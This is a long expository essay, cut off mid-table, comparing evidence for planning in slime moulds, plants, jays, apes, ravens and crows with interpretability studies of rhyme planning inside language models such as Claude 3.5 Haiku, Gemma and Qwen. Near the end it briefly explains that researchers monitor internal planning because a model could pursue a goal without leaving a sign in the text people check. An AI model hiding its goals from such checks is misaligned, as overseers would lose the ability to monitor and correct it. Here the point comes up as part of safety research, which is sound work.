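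The evidence that peas learn by association is weaker. In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Monica Gagliano and colleagues trained pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes for three days. A fan always blew before a light came on, either from the same arm as the light or from the opposite one. Afterwards, the fan alone influenced which arm the trained seedlings grew into, but it had no such effect on untrained seedlings. In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), Kasey Markel repeated the procedure with a blinded analysis, in which the person scoring the results does not know how each plant was trained, and did not find the effect. One failed replication does not show that peas cannot learn, but this one used more plants than the original study.

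### Basal cognition and its critics

Many biologists who use these words do so on principle. A research programme called basal cognition starts with the simplest organisms and treats cognition as something that evolved gradually, beginning long before nerves. Pamela Lyon, one of its leading proponents, defines cognition as the mechanisms by which an organism gets to know its surroundings, values them and deals with them productively to survive, grow and reproduce. Every living thing has some degree of cognition by this definition.

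The programme has evidence that brains and brainless cells share some principles. When *Physarum* chooses between a short and a long route, for example, its choice depends on the ratio of their lengths rather than the absolute difference. People, birds and insects compare many quantities in the same way. If such patterns are older than brains, researchers who study only animals with brains could wrongly conclude that the patterns originated with brains.

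The biologist Michael Levin wants to extend the approach to cells, tissues and molecular networks. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, focus on intelligence, which they understand, following the psychologist William James, as some ability to reach the same goal by different means. They propose to measure it by comparing an organism's search with a random one:

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the organism's search)

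A score of 2 means the organism's search is a hundred times more efficient. The paper's models of an amoeba following a chemical and of a flatworm regrowing its head give advantages from 200-fold to 10²¹-fold, or scores from about 2.3 to 21.

Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2018) go further in *Slime mould*, which Levin co-wrote, claiming that slime moulds "know" things through a "proto-consciousness". They say this knowledge differs from a thermostat's automatic responses because it involves evaluation. But in their first example, the mould avoids areas where the concentration of a repellent exceeds a threshold, which is very close to how a thermostat works. Their fuller argument relies on control systems inside the cell that are partly independent of the processes they regulate. That might justify saying that the mould "regulates", but it is far from evidence of consciousness.

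Chis-Ciure and Levin report an objection from the philosopher Fred Adams, who accuses the programme of stretching the meanings of "learning", "memory" and "decision-making". He reserves cognition for systems with representations, meaning internal states that stand for something and can be wrong about it. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with the example of the flatworm. An electrical pattern in its body determines how many heads it will grow after an injury, which can differ from how many it has now, and researchers can rewrite this pattern. The pattern is a much better candidate for a representation of the future than anything in the tube model, so requiring representations need not rule out systems other than brains.

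A different criticism is that the broad definition covers too much to distinguish between cases. Severs and Wang (2025) attribute decisions to organisms without brains, but in *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* they warn that a definition of decision-making can become so broad that it covers nearly any adaptive response, including reflexes. If every organism is cognitive, calling a mould cognitive does not distinguish it from a bacterium or a crow.

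Measuring cognition by degree is meant to solve this problem, but the search-efficiency score only partly does so. Observers choose the search task and the random search used as the baseline. A high score also does not show what kind of mechanism produced it. Water running downhill would score highly, because it reaches the sea far more efficiently than water moving at random.

Rosciglione (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* but still allows for cognition without a brain. She requires an organism to combine several signals according to context, select flexibly among responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that simple stimulus and response can't explain. She argues that plants can meet these conditions without being intelligent in the sense usually applied to animals. Smith-Ferguson and Beekman,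 two slime mould researchers whom Reid cites, would drop the term "cognition" and discuss types of information processing instead.

### Predictions about new tasks

Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that mental descriptions should be judged by whether they lead to discoveries. By this standard, describing slime moulds as deciding has had some success. People who are indifferent between two options sometimes develop a preference when offered a third, inferior one. Researchers tested the slime mould *Physarum* for this effect with combinations of food and light, and its preference shifted too. A biologist who thought of the mould only as something that flows towards food would have had little reason to run the experiment.

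"Plans" describes the moulds less well. Reid and Beekman put moulds in a maze with more than 32,000 routes, and the moulds often settled on longer paths than necessary. The researchers then changed the maze. A planner, under the rough definition given earlier, would go straight to a working route, but the moulds often withdrew completely, flowed through the maze again and pruned a new network. The new network always followed a shortest path, but the moulds had to regrow through the maze to find it.

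The slime trail most clearly shows the difference between a mental description and a plainer one. Reid writes that the trail essentially lets the mould build up a map of the area it has explored. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues tested moulds in open mazes with scattered obstacles, in corridors with two junctions, and in corridors with three junctions and long dead ends, then repeated the tests on surfaces already coated with slime. The trail helped in the open mazes and the simpler corridors, but not in the most complex ones. A mould that had entered a dead end there could not quickly go back, because its own slime covered the way out. Someone who knew only that the mould avoids its own slime could have predicted this failure. Thinking of the trail as a map would have led them to expect it to help most in the hardest maze, since a person with a map who took a wrong turning would go back and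 try another way.

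## Birds and apes that prepare for later

A person who has just eaten a large dinner can still go out and buy breakfast. The psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed that other animals can act only on needs they feel at the time. According to this idea, called the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, anything an animal does that seems to prepare for later is either an inborn routine or a response to its present state. A squirrel burying nuts in its first autumn has never been through a winter, so it is probably following an inborn routine. A lion lying in wait for a zebra is responding to hunger it already feels.

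Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, turned this into a test with three controls. The animal must not feel the need it is preparing for when it acts, or its present hunger could explain the act. The act must be new to it in some way, which rules out inborn routines and old habits. Its training must not have rewarded the act, since animals repeat what they have been rewarded for. An animal that still prepares under these conditions is a much better candidate for planning than a slime mould that slows down when the next cold spell is due.

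### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Western scrub-jays, members of the crow family (corvids), hide food and come back for it later. Raby and colleagues (2007) used this habit to test the hypothesis. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Over six days, each jay spent some mornings in a compartment that contained breakfast and others in one that had no food for the first two hours. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, the jays could store food in both compartments. Until then the experimenters had provided only powdered food, which jays cannot hide, so no bird had gained from storing food in either place.

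Although they were not hungry, the eight jays stored an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time. If jays had no preference, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time. In a second experiment, the compartments offered different breakfasts, and the jays tended to store in each the food it usually lacked.

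This comes close to meeting all three controls. Jays store food naturally, but no past reward had taught these birds where to put it. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, that jays may tend to put each food where they haven't found it before. Spreading supplies would protect them from a thief that raids only one kind of store. A jay with this tendency would favour the compartment without breakfast even if it had no expectations about the next morning.

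Amodio and colleagues tested the two explanations with Eurasian jays. In one experiment, each bird visited three compartments, A, B and C, in rotation and found food every other day. By the ninth day, a bird that found food on the first day had found it twice in A, once in B and twice in C. If the bird spreads its supplies, it should store most in B. If it follows the schedule forward, it should expect to be in A on the tenth day with nothing to eat, and should store most there.

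The six jays that completed this experiment did neither, and spread their food fairly evenly. In a statistical comparison of the explanations, "no preference" had a probability of 72%, spreading 16% and planning 0.2%. An earlier version with two kinds of food also supported neither account. This doesn't overturn the scrub-jay result, because the species was different and the schedule was harder to follow, with food coming and going in every compartment. Amodio and colleagues want other researchers to repeat both studies.

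### Apes and ravens that save tools

Even if jays plan for breakfast, they might be able to plan only when storing food. Tool use offers a broader test. In a "spoon test", an animal has to pick an object now that it can use only later. The idea comes from an Estonian folktale, retold in Science News' *Mental Leap*, in which a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. Such tests relax the first control, since an ape presumably wants grapes both when it chooses the tool and when it uses it, so it is preparing for a future opportunity but not necessarily a future need.

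Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported the best-known version in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They taught bonobos and orangutans to get grapes out of an apparatus by inserting a tube. In the test, an ape could see the apparatus but not reach it, and could choose between the tube and three useless objects. It then had to leave the room for an hour, while the experimenters cleared away whatever it left behind. If it took the tube with it and brought it back, it could get the grapes.

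Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 trials each. They succeeded in seven on average, but one succeeded in 15 and another in two. An ape choosing at random would have picked the right tool, a tube, about four times. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then faced a 14-hour delay, and came back with the tube about half the time. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli was unconvinced. He told Science News that the apes knew how to use the tube but had no experience with the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes also brought the tube back consistently only after several trials, as he would expect if they were learning to associate it with grapes.

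Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, answered some of these doubts by testing five hand-raised ravens. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so inborn routines are an unlikely explanation. The ravens learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to give a token to a person in exchange for food. Before the tests, they also handled the objects that would serve as wrong choices and found that these did not open the box. In the tests, each raven chose an item from a tray. In all but the final experiment, it could use the item only later. Some trays also held a small piece of food that the bird could eat at once.

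| Delay before use | Small reward on the tray | Ravens picked the tool | Ravens picked the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

When the tray held the small reward but no tool or token, the ravens took the reward every time.

Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons for thinking the ravens were planning. First, all four birds in each of the two tests picked the useful object on their first trial, so they could not have formed the habit during the test. Second, the ravens picked the tool or token more often when they could use it immediately than when they had to wait. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that the delay should have made no difference if the object had simply become attractive in itself.

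### Lind's simulated learners

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested a simpler explanation by simulating the same experiments with animals that learn only by association and cannot imagine the future. The key process is conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A rabbit that has often heard a click before being fed will learn to do things that produce only the click.

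Lind's learners store two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of doing something in response to a particular object or situation. The other, w, is the value of the object or situation itself. After each step, the learner adjusts both according to what came next:

change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of what came next, w′ is its stored value, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the good food to 6, and the starting value of every action to 1.

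Suppose a simulated raven takes a token, meets the experimenter, hands over the token and gets the food. After this first exchange, the experimenter has a stored value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The value of taking the token has fallen from 1 to 0.8, because the experimenter was worth nothing when the raven took the token. From the second exchange onwards, the experimenter's value passes back to the token. If the raven completes every exchange, taking the token is worth about 3.9 after ten exchanges and almost 6 after 35, the number of training trials the real ravens had. These last two figures leave out a small amount that Lind subtracts for each action.

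The learner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's stored value and β sets how closely the learner follows those values. Lind used β = 1. Five attempts with a useless object reduce the value of taking it to about 0.33. On a tray with three such objects, the simulated raven would pick the token about 99% of the time. Adding a small reward worth 2 lowers this only to about 97%. The raven favors the token because taking it has the highest stored value, and it does so without representing the exchange that will take place 15 minutes later, even though its choice looks like self-control.

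Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of both studies, and the results matched the main patterns. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, which had less training and no chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens also chose less accurately when a small reward was available and the delay was 15 minutes, and almost perfectly when there was no delay. In the model, they improve without a delay because rewards are more frequent, as every correct choice can lead directly to food. The first-trial argument also fails, because the token had already acquired its value in training.

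The simulated ravens, however, picked the tool less often than the real ones, which Lind attributes partly to the real birds' long experience with people and objects. The model did worst on a final ape experiment, in which new apes received the reward for bringing the tool back but did not have to use it. The real apes seldom brought it, and Mulcahy and Call took this as evidence that the apes in the earlier experiments had been planning to use the tool. Lind replies that the apes may just have found it harder to connect the tool with a reward that came much later and did not depend on using it.

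A simulation like this shows that associative learning could have produced most of the results, though not that it did. Lind claims only that nobody can rule it out, and he excludes the jays, whose food storing probably depends on inborn specialisations that his model lacks. Even so, the simulation makes the ape and raven results weak evidence of planning. In a reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no predisposition. As Lind points out, his simulated learners meet this definition. A definition that requires the animal to represent the future result would exclude them, but the experiments did not test whether the animals do this.

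A behavioural test therefore means little until someone has given it to a simpler learner, and the choice of learner matters. Lind also simulated learners that lacked the stored value w and so could learn only from rewards that immediately followed an action. They failed the tests in both studies and increasingly took the small reward. A researcher who tried only these learners would have wrongly concluded that associative learning could not explain the results.

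### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

Animal psychologists have long preferred simpler explanations. In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough, a rule psychologists now call Morgan's canon. His terrier Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident while looking out through the railings, and then slowly get better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

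The canon is a rule for what to assume when the evidence is equal, and it is a poor reason to stop looking for better evidence. It can also be unclear which explanation is simpler. In most other experiments on jays that store food for the future, the birds had several chances to store it and could have repeated whatever had worked best. Repetition cannot explain the breakfast experiment, in which they had only one chance. A tendency to spread food explains that result, but not all the others. The sceptic therefore needs both explanations to account for every experiment, whereas an ability to plan would account for them all.

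The opposite error is to deny that an animal has a capacity because it isn't humanlike. *Mental time travel and the shaping of the human mind* (Suddendorf, Addis and Corballis, 2009) argues that experiments have not established that animals have a capacity comparable to the human ability to consciously relive past events and simulate future ones. That may be right, but a jay could represent tomorrow's empty room without reliving anything. It might also plan only for food, which would be narrower than human planning but would still be planning if the jay acted because of a future result it represented.

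Several bird species perform about as well as primates in tests such as waiting for a better reward. Researchers who use humans as the yardstick can overlook such animals. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* notes that this yardstick would lead them to expect humanlike skills in great apes and much less from distant relatives.

### A harder test for crows

Sceptics and supporters of animal planning worked together on a stricter spoon test and registered their method in advance. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) designed the test so that each tool would be right on some occasions and wrong on others, and an animal that simply took the most valuable object would often fail. In an earlier study, children under five remembered which problem they had seen but chose at chance between two objects that had both been useful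 before. Children of that age could therefore pass an ordinary spoon test just by choosing the object with the better history.

The crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then learned the order of events, using only the tube. A crow saw the apparatus with food in it, moved to another compartment, and five minutes later chose from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the apparatus. In the test, the experimenters replaced the tube with the platform on some trials and with the dispenser on others. The stick had brought the most food during training on this sequence, so a crow that chose only by past reward should have picked it every time.

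Four of the nine crows that began training reached this stage, and each had ten trials. One chose correctly nine times, two chose correctly seven times and one three times. Random choice would average two correct choices. The crows never took the ball or the apple, so they may have learned to ignore both. Even if they were choosing among only the three tools, the three best crows did better than chance.

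This is stronger evidence than the raven results, because a learner that values each tool separately would fail. But Boeckle and colleagues argued against associative learning without simulating it, and they accept that they cannot completely rule it out. The crows already knew from training that the stone went with the platform. If remembering the platform worked as a cue just as seeing it did, a crow could pick the stone without expecting to use it. As a further control, Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that had only linked the platform with the stone should still take the stone, while one preparing to use the stone should take the apple.

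## The rhyming couplet

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, change some of them while it is writing, and see what it writes instead. This is close to removing a crow's memory of the platform to see whether it still picks the stone, which a biologist can't do. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this method to test whether one of the company's Claude models plans its rhymes.

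### Changing a model while it writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The model uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its basic training rewards only predicting the next token, so one might expect it to write each line without planning ahead.

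The model also computes a great deal that never appears in the text. A stack of layers processes each token and builds a long list of numbers for it, called the hidden state. Components called attention heads copy information from the hidden states of earlier tokens to those of later ones. Whatever the model computes at the end of one line therefore remains available while it writes the next, so the model could store a plan for the next line there.

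The numbers are hard to interpret individually because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The imitation has 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, and only a small share of them are active at once. The researchers label a feature, such as "rabbit", by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. They can then suppress a feature by subtracting its pattern from the original model's activity, or insert one by adding its pattern, and let the model continue writing.

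The experiment passes McDermott's renaming test. If the researchers had called the "rabbit" feature G1073, they could still have checked whether suppressing it stops the model from writing "rabbit".

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to make sense and rhyme with "grab it". A model could do both by writing sensible words until it reaches the end and only then picking one that rhymes, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

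The researchers found evidence that Haiku planned its rhyme before writing the second line. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and inserted a "green" feature from another poem, Haiku tended to end the line with "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme. This change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break, not at the other tokens they tried.

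The middle of the line is better evidence of planning than the end. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made Haiku more likely to write "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, it could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. So Haiku wrote "like" partly because it already represented the later word "rabbit", which fits the strict sense of planning. Lind's simulated ravens had no representation of what came later.

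To test how general this was, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This shows that Haiku can usually write towards a word that someone else has inserted. It is weaker evidence of how often Haiku picks a word in advance on its own. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. In the other half, either their method missed the features or Haiku didn't plan.

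Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They found the features in an imperfect imitation of the model, so they also tested them on the original. They call their examples "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in certain cases but not how common it is. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the company has not released the model's internal numbers.

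### Why decoding does not show planning

Researchers often use an easier method called probing, in which they train a simple formula, the probe, to predict something from a hidden state. If a probe can predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, the word is "decodable" there, but this alone doesn't show that the model has planned the rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a counterexample. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. Information can also be present without affecting anything the model does. In a couplet, attention heads may routinely copy the sound of "grab it" to the line break, and a probe would then find the rhyme there even if nothing the model does later depends on that copy.

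A probe can also compute the answer instead of reading it from the model. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode the route that a language model had not chosen in small worlds described in text. In one version of the experiment, a probe that could identify the chosen route could get the other by elimination. Sion then designed pairs of worlds that removed this shortcut, and the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model did not represent the other route, because a failed probe may be too weak to find a representation that exists.

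An intervention can show whether a model uses a piece of information, which a probe can't. If researchers change the information and the model still writes the same line, the information probably wasn't guiding it. A different line doesn't prove that the information was guiding the model, because a large enough disturbance will change what any model writes. Good experiments therefore include a control, such as an equally large change that has nothing to do with the rhyme.

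### Three definitions of planning

Since the Haiku study, three teams have turned the idea into definitions that other researchers can apply to models with public internals. Nainani, Watts and colleagues published the first in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). Hanna and Ameisen published another in 2026, as did Ma and Rui in *Where's the Plan?*. The table applies each definition to the carrot couplet.

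| Source | Requirements | In the carrot couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | *Future-token encoding*: an early feature points to a later word. *Precursor influence*: suppressing it changes the word the model is about to write and at least one word on the way, and removes the later word | Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changes "like", alters the words after it and removes "rabbit" |
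| Hanna and Ameisen | *Forward planning*: an early representation causes the later word. *Backward planning*: the same representation causes wording that prepares for it | The "rabbit" features cause both the final "rabbit" and the comparison that leads up to it |
| Ma and Rui | *Planning-compatible representation*: a probe can predict the rhyme word much better from one position than from others. *Causally active planning site*: replacing the hidden state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme redirects the line to that rhyme | A probe can predict "rabbit" at the line break. Replacing the hidden state there with one from a line ending in "pain" produces a rhyme for "pain" |

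Ma and Rui treat their two notions as a weaker and a stricter standard, whereas the other two teams each require both of their conditions for planning. Hanna and Ameisen set the strictest requirement for the words before the planned ending, which must suit that ending. In their example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may lead it to write "Austin" later. But any model would write "is" next, so "is" shows no backward planning. Nainani and colleagues require only that at least one of the words before the ending changes. Ma and Rui's stricter standard doesn't cover those words, so a model could meet it by storing a rhyme at the line break and using it only at the last word.

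Haiku appears to meet all three definitions in this couplet, although Lindsey and colleagues changed selected features rather than replacing a whole hidden state. Other models gave different results.

### Gemma-2-2B improvises

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The team checked each prediction leading up to the rhyme and found no feature that met both criteria. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where features for sounds seem to have combined with features for compulsion, such as "had to grab". The team's working hypothesis is that Gemma-2-2B improvised.

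Both models wrote an acceptable rhyme, so a test that scored only the finished line, as most puzzle tests score only the answer, would pass both without detecting the difference. This is a small, real example of Block's argument that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour.

The same model sometimes plans when it writes code. The team classified it as planning in 13 of 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, and as improvising in 11. The other 36 fell into neither group. In one task, the model had to sort pairs of items by the second item in each, which means writing a "1" near the end of the instruction, since programmers count from 0. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens earlier and helped cause the model to write a comma. When the team suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

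Nainani and colleagues put doubtful cases in a "can't say" group. In some, the supposed goal was already in the prompt, so the model may only have been retrieving it from there. In others, suppressing the feature produced nonsense, in one case just "the" repeated, which suggests the researchers had broken the model rather than removed a plan.

A model can also plan badly. An earlier version of Gemma-2-2B, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was writing towards two different formulas at once. When the researchers suppressed a feature for the wrong formula, the model produced the right answer.

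### Qwen-3 and the accountant

Hanna and Ameisen began with a simpler task than writing a poem. They gave models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally ends with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", a model has to take account of a word it hasn't written yet. Correct uses of "a" are poor evidence of this, because a model that always wrote "a", the more common article, would also get them right.

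The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The versions with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the one with 14 billion wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When the researchers suppressed features for the coming word, such as "accountant", the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied the activity of these features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, performance improved sharply, even in the 4 and 8 billion versions. Boosting random features didn't help.

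Hanna and Ameisen also tested a less interesting explanation, that the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When they boosted the feature again while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that favour "an". The models also adjusted the verb in "there is 1", as in a sentence about how many dogs are left. This helps answer the objection that "an accountant" is in effect a single long word, because "there is 1" is harder to see that way.

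Couplets were harder for the 14-billion-parameter model, which rhymed about 60% of the time across 985 opening lines. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and inserted features for another. The larger models ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often in each case, so the altered wording had not made the rhyme more likely. In a few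 poems, features for a particular word did appear shortly before it, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen think these may be the beginnings of planning for short phrases.

### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui compared what a probe can find with what a model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. For the largest model in each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. This gap grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. By their weaker standard, all three families have representations compatible with planning.

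For the stricter test, they used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They saved the hidden state from the "fear" version and put it into the model as it completed the "fright" version. If the new line rhymed with "fear", as in "hoped that someone would appear", the replacement had redirected it. They tried this at the last word of the first line and at the line break, with five pairs of prompts and 20 attempts for each. These are some of the results when they replaced the hidden states in every layer at once:

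| Model | Redirected from the last word | Redirected from the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on what was stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the redirection rate at the line break peaked at 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the early layers, changing the last word redirected the rhyme. From about layer 30 of 62, changing the line break did so instead, as if the model had moved the information there. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing the information that those heads carried from the last word to the line break gave a redirection rate of 57%, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

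In the other models, the rhyme could be decoded at the line break, but the information there had almost no effect. These models seem to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they need it. Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3 fits this well.

The result for Gemma-3-27B is less certain than the contrast suggests. It comes from five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui also point out that inserted information might influence the model even if the model doesn't normally use its own information at that place. Suppressing what is already there, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", avoids this problem.

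### Universal or rare

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models and call implicit planning (planning that doesn't appear in the text) a "universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two, then added it to the hidden state at the end of a first line. After a line about a bird's wing, one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

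Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by intervening at the last word of the first line, and Ma and Rui had similar success with most of theirs. But this intervention can't show whether a model planned the rhyme, because altering the hidden state at "grab it" would also change the ending of a model that only refers back to those words when it produces the rhyme. At the line break, Maar and colleagues found a strong effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, neither of which Ma and Rui tested.

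The teams also report different results on backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete the rest. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording must have prepared for it to some extent. Hanna and Ameisen found no such preparation for the rhymes they inserted. Both results could be right if the models choose a rhyme only two or three words before the end of the line. The words just before the last one would then hint at the rhyme, even though the model had no plan when the line began.

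These differences would matter if a company or regulator made "plans internally" a threshold of concern. A model with 1 billion parameters would already meet Maar and colleagues' definition, but only one of Ma and Rui's 14 models would meet their stricter one, and Llama-3 70B would not.

### A distance of eight tokens

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break. "Accountant" is only two tokens from the point where the model has to choose its article. Anthropic says in its summary that Claude plans "many words ahead", but in the carrot couplet this means seven words. Anthropic also calls the result powerful evidence that models "may think on much longer horizons", but an experiment on single lines of verse can't establish that.

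Outside poetry, even decoding finds little this far ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, and the probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than guesses from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a similar decline over eight tokens in models' chains of thought, except in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern. As Sion's caution about failed probes implies, these results don't prove that longer plans are absent.

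The models are also old or small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size within one family, so larger models may plan further ahead. They suggest that training in which a model has to continue from its own earlier words could further encourage planning. Ordinary training on text does little to encourage it, because the text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a".

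They monitor this ability because a model that planned well internally could pursue a goal without leaving any sign of it in the text that people check. They observed little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3. But an AI system that works on a task for hours can write its plan in its chain of thought or in a file and reread it at each step, so it doesn't need to keep the whole plan in its hidden states. Whether a model can plan a couplet backwards therefore may not show whether it can complete a long project. Planning over hours of work needs a separate measure, such as the length of the tasks that a system can finish.

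## Tests of reasoning and understanding in AI models

Most researchers cannot look inside the strongest commercial models, but they can run transfer tests, which change a task and check whether the model succeeds at the new version. A similar test can distinguish a child who has learned to multiply from one who has memorised a worksheet, because only the first can multiply numbers she hasn't seen before. Since 2025, researchers have used transfer tests to argue that AI models do not really reason, or do not understand what they are doing. Some of these arguments have held up much better than others.

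### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple ran the best-known of these tests for *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models. These are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models tested included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Scores on mathematics exams are hard to interpret because a model may have seen the questions in training, so the researchers chose four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. They wrote programs to check every move.

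In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc can never sit on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to get back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

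Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue counters that start at opposite ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. In the fourth puzzle, Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

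Each model had 25 attempts at each size. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs (31 moves), but the models began to fail at around eight (255 moves). Versions that answered without a long chain of thought did about as well or better on the easiest puzzles and worse on the medium ones. They also failed on the hardest.

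As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chains of thought became shorter, although it was well below its output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help in the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, even though following a method should be easier than finding one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

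A sharp fall in accuracy doesn't establish this, because small errors add up quickly in long puzzles. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With p = 0.999:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
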